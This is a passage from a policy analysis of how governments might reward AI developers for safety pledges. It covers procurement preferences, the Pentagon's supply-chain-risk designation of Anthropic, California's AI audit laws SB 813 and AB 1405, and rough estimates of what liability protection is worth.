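A contract the size of the July 2025 awards would be enough for most of the access range, but only if the firm would not have won it anyway. The lowest estimate for the release pledge is several times that amount. The pacing pledge would require the government to spend more on each developer than Anthropic earned from all its customers in most of 2026.

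A preference that covered a parent company's other business would be far more powerful, at least for xAI. Mint notes that SpaceX told investors good relations with government agencies were critical to its business. But the government depends on SpaceX to reach orbit and would struggle to cancel launches over an AI pledge. Meta, by contrast, has little to lose, because it received no business in either of the two Pentagon rounds.

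### Purchases that other buyers copy

Government purchases can matter more than their size suggests if private customers make similar purchases. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied this in California, where some cities had required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for green construction. The rules did not bind private developers.

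Simcoe and Toffel matched these cities with similar ones that had no such rule and compared private construction over several years. They also used instrumental variables, a method for estimating a policy's effect when places choose whether to adopt it. They found that the rules led private developers to use the standard more and local building professionals to invest more in expertise in the standard. Cities that adopt green rules tend to have greener residents, so some doubt remains about how much of the difference the rules caused, though the matching and the instruments reduce that doubt.

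The way public purchasing can spread a building standard may be more useful here than the analogy between buildings and AI. Property developers hesitate to build to a green standard that few local architects know, and architects have little reason to learn it while few developers want it. A city that buys several green buildings gives both groups a reason to start. AI has a similar shortage of qualified evaluators. A government that bought only from AI developers with outside evaluators would help create a profession that banks and hospitals could rely on when choosing their own suppliers.

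If customers representing 5 per cent of Anthropic's $81bn run rate adopted the government's rule, it would apply to about $4bn of revenue a year, roughly twenty times the ceiling of the company's Pentagon contract. The rule would have to favour signers clearly enough for those customers to copy it. Adoption would also take years, which suits a standing requirement for evaluators better than a one-year limit on training. Private buyers can also follow the government in avoiding a careful supplier. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that official attitudes could affect its commercial customers and partners.

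### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense has shown that a buyer can punish restraint as well as reward it. It started using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and six months later it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company then agreed to give up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

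The two sides could not agree on those last restrictions. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, a label it normally uses for firms with links to foreign adversaries. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so Anthropic could lose business from those contractors as well as from the Pentagon.

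Anthropic challenged the two designations separately. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as retaliation for the company's public statements, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

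The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the contract allowed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. The court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its own models, so this reasoning could apply to any supplier that limits how the military uses them. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

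Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

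Meanwhile, the Pentagon has replaced Claude, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a rapid migration to other suppliers. All eight companies in the May agreements accepted "lawful operational use" of their technology. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that the military had sought a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, still called Anthropic a supply chain risk the day after its stock-market listing, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

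OpenAI had also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon accepted it as a supplier. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that legal experts doubt these limits mean much without explicit exceptions in the contract. The Pentagon may therefore have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's power to enforce them. It accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, which Anthropic denied.

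Some consumers sided with Anthropic. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose by 295 per cent in a day after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal at the end of February. Downloads of Claude rose by 51 per cent on the same day. These are one-day changes, so they do not show how many people changed their habits or stopped paying. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half between the second and third quarters. thezvi considered that slow by the company's standards, but blamed unpopular models and a problem with data retention rather than the Pentagon.

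Anthropic could withstand the punishment because it had few government customers to lose. The same punishment might deter a developer that depends more on government customers. Some of the three pledges are also more likely to provoke it than others. The access pledge would not stop the military from using a model, although evaluators with employee-like access might raise security concerns. Under the release pledge, a developer might have to withhold a new model that the Pentagon wanted immediately, and under the pacing pledge, it might not have trained the model at all.

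Anthropic held out alone in the dispute, and the Pentagon could turn to eight other suppliers. If all of them had been bound by the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept those terms, use weaker models or force the companies to comply. A joint refusal to supply would have created problems under competition law, but holding out alone was clearly worse for Anthropic than holding out with the others would have been.

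### California's audit laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws that could have tied legal protection to safety checks. The first creates a category of expert auditors called independent verification organisations, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set out how auditors can qualify.

A developer gets very little from hiring an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law does not require audits, and it gives audited firms no immunity, state endorsement or preference in public contracts. Courts generally already let companies show that they followed recognised safety standards, so the clause may add little to their defence.

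Earlier drafts of the bill offered much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill would first have made certification an affirmative defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, so a certified developer could have defeated such a claim by proving it had the certificate. A later draft created a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person would have had to overcome to win. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill.

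The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells audits of whether an AI company's controls comply with state law must join a public registry from 1 January 2029. Auditors may not check their own work or seek a job with a client during an audit. They must keep their records for at least ten years and describe anything they could not examine. The law gives no legal privilege to developers that hire registered auditors.

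The two laws could still help the sponsor of an access pledge, who could name designated organisations as evaluators in the contract instead of inventing a test of competence and independence. SB 813 also bars these organisations from accepting payment that depends on the result of an assessment, which would suit a pledge whose signers paid for their own evaluators. But the first organisations may not be designated until 2028, and an audit of internal controls is much narrower than employee-like access.

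### What protection from lawsuits is worth

The value of legal protection depends on how likely a developer is to lose a large case and how much the protection lowers that risk. Suppose a developer faces a 2 per cent chance each year of paying $10bn for injuries or property damage. Its expected cost is $200m a year. The table applies rough guesses about how much of that cost each version of SB 813 would remove.

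| Legal effect of certification or an audit | Assumed reduction in damages | Value to the developer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defence, as in an early draft | 90% | $180m |
| Presumption of reasonable care, as in a later draft | 30% | $60m |
| Relevant evidence, as in the enacted law | 0–5% | $0–10m |

An affirmative defence would be worth more than the highest estimated refund bonus for the access pledge, $0.12bn. The presumption would be worth about half as much, and the enacted clause might not cover even the lowest estimated signing cost. The yearly chance of a $10bn judgment would have to be nearly 7 per cent for the affirmative defence to match the release pledge's low-end cost to Anthropic of $0.6bn, and 83 per cent for the pacing pledge. These figures also assume that the protection applies everywhere, but a California statute would not protect a developer from claims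 under another state's law.

Past payments are a poor guide to the value of liability protection because the largest have had little to do with safety. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5bn over its use of pirated books, and neither draft of SB 813 would have covered that claim. Nuclear power is a closer comparison because US law has limited the industry's liability for accidents since 1957. Dubin and Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the limit was worth about $22m a year per reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $0.6m in 2008. The estimates differed by a factor of more than 30, even with decades of operating records.

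Rare disasters could make protection worth much more than the table shows. If Anthropic saw a one-in-1,000 chance each year of damages that would wipe out its $1.5tn value, full protection from them would be worth up to $1.5bn a year. But after an accident on that scale, Anthropic would probably also lose most of its customers and face strict regulation, so a legal defence would preserve only part of its value.

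Other people lose what a developer gains from such a defence. In the first row of the table, injured people would receive $180m a year less on average, and the developer would have less reason to prevent accidents. The exchange makes sense only if the pledge reduces harm by more than the protection increases it. The access pledge might do that if the evaluators found serious problems and the firm had to fix them. The exchange would almost certainly not make sense if a firm received a privilege merely for signing a pledge that failed.

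Congress made a similar exchange in the SAFETY Act of 2002, which caps the damages that sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology face after a terrorist attack and requires them to carry insurance up to the cap. A privilege for AI developers could include the same insurance requirement, so that victims would have some money to claim. Protecting developers in every state would require a federal law.

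### Small firms, weaker products and changes of government

A preference for signers could protect large developers from new competitors. A team of evaluators, estimated earlier at $20m to $50m a year, would cost less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, but 20 to 50 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $100m. If only the five frontier developers could sign, smaller firms would lose public contracts however careful they were. The government could open the preference to any developer and require less from those with less capable models, although each exception would give developers a reason to claim they qualify for it. SB 813 requires the state to include engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups, which may help small firms or give large ones more influence over the standards.

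Poor audits could also reduce a procurement preference for safety to a formality. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a registry without them would encourage audits of questionable quality. The enacted law directs auditors to follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, so her objection still applies where none do. If a government bought from any developer with an audit, it would then reward the firms with the most lenient auditors.

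Government users might also get worse products. If the best model for finding software flaws came from a developer that had refused to sign, an agency would have to choose between the preference and its own security. The Pentagon faced a similar choice with Anthropic. It used the company's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, and Michael said in May that the government was handling the company's cybersecurity model as a separate matter. Officials are likely to make such exceptions to any preference once the product is good enough, so a leading developer can expect one even if it refuses to sign.

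A limited price preference would reduce this problem. If agencies treated a signer's bid as 10 per cent cheaper than it was, a strong model from a holdout could still win. On a $200m contract, the government would pay at most about $20m more than necessary. But the preference would also be worth less to the developers, and $20m would not sway any of the five, except perhaps on the access pledge.

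The harder problem is that a government may withdraw the preference. Anthropic won a new Pentagon contract and was labelled a supply chain risk eight months later, under the same administration. For a firm that discounts future profits at 10 per cent, a preference that yields $0.1bn a year for ten years is worth about $0.61bn today if it is certain to last, but only $0.17bn if there is a 30 per cent chance each year that the government will cancel it. An escrow agent can hold a cash bonus to protect it from a change of policy, but cannot hold ten years of future purchases. Federal contracts also usually let the government end them for its own convenience, in which case the supplier cannot recover the profit it expected on the cancelled work.

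Legal protection in a statute is harder to withdraw, because the legislature has to vote again. A developer would still want it to cover any model released while the law was in force, even if the claim came after the law ended. Otherwise the developer could spend a year under a pledge and lose the protection before anyone sued. Developers also have reason to wait until a privilege becomes law before they sign, because SB 813 shrank from a complete defence to a sentence about evidence in a single legislative session.
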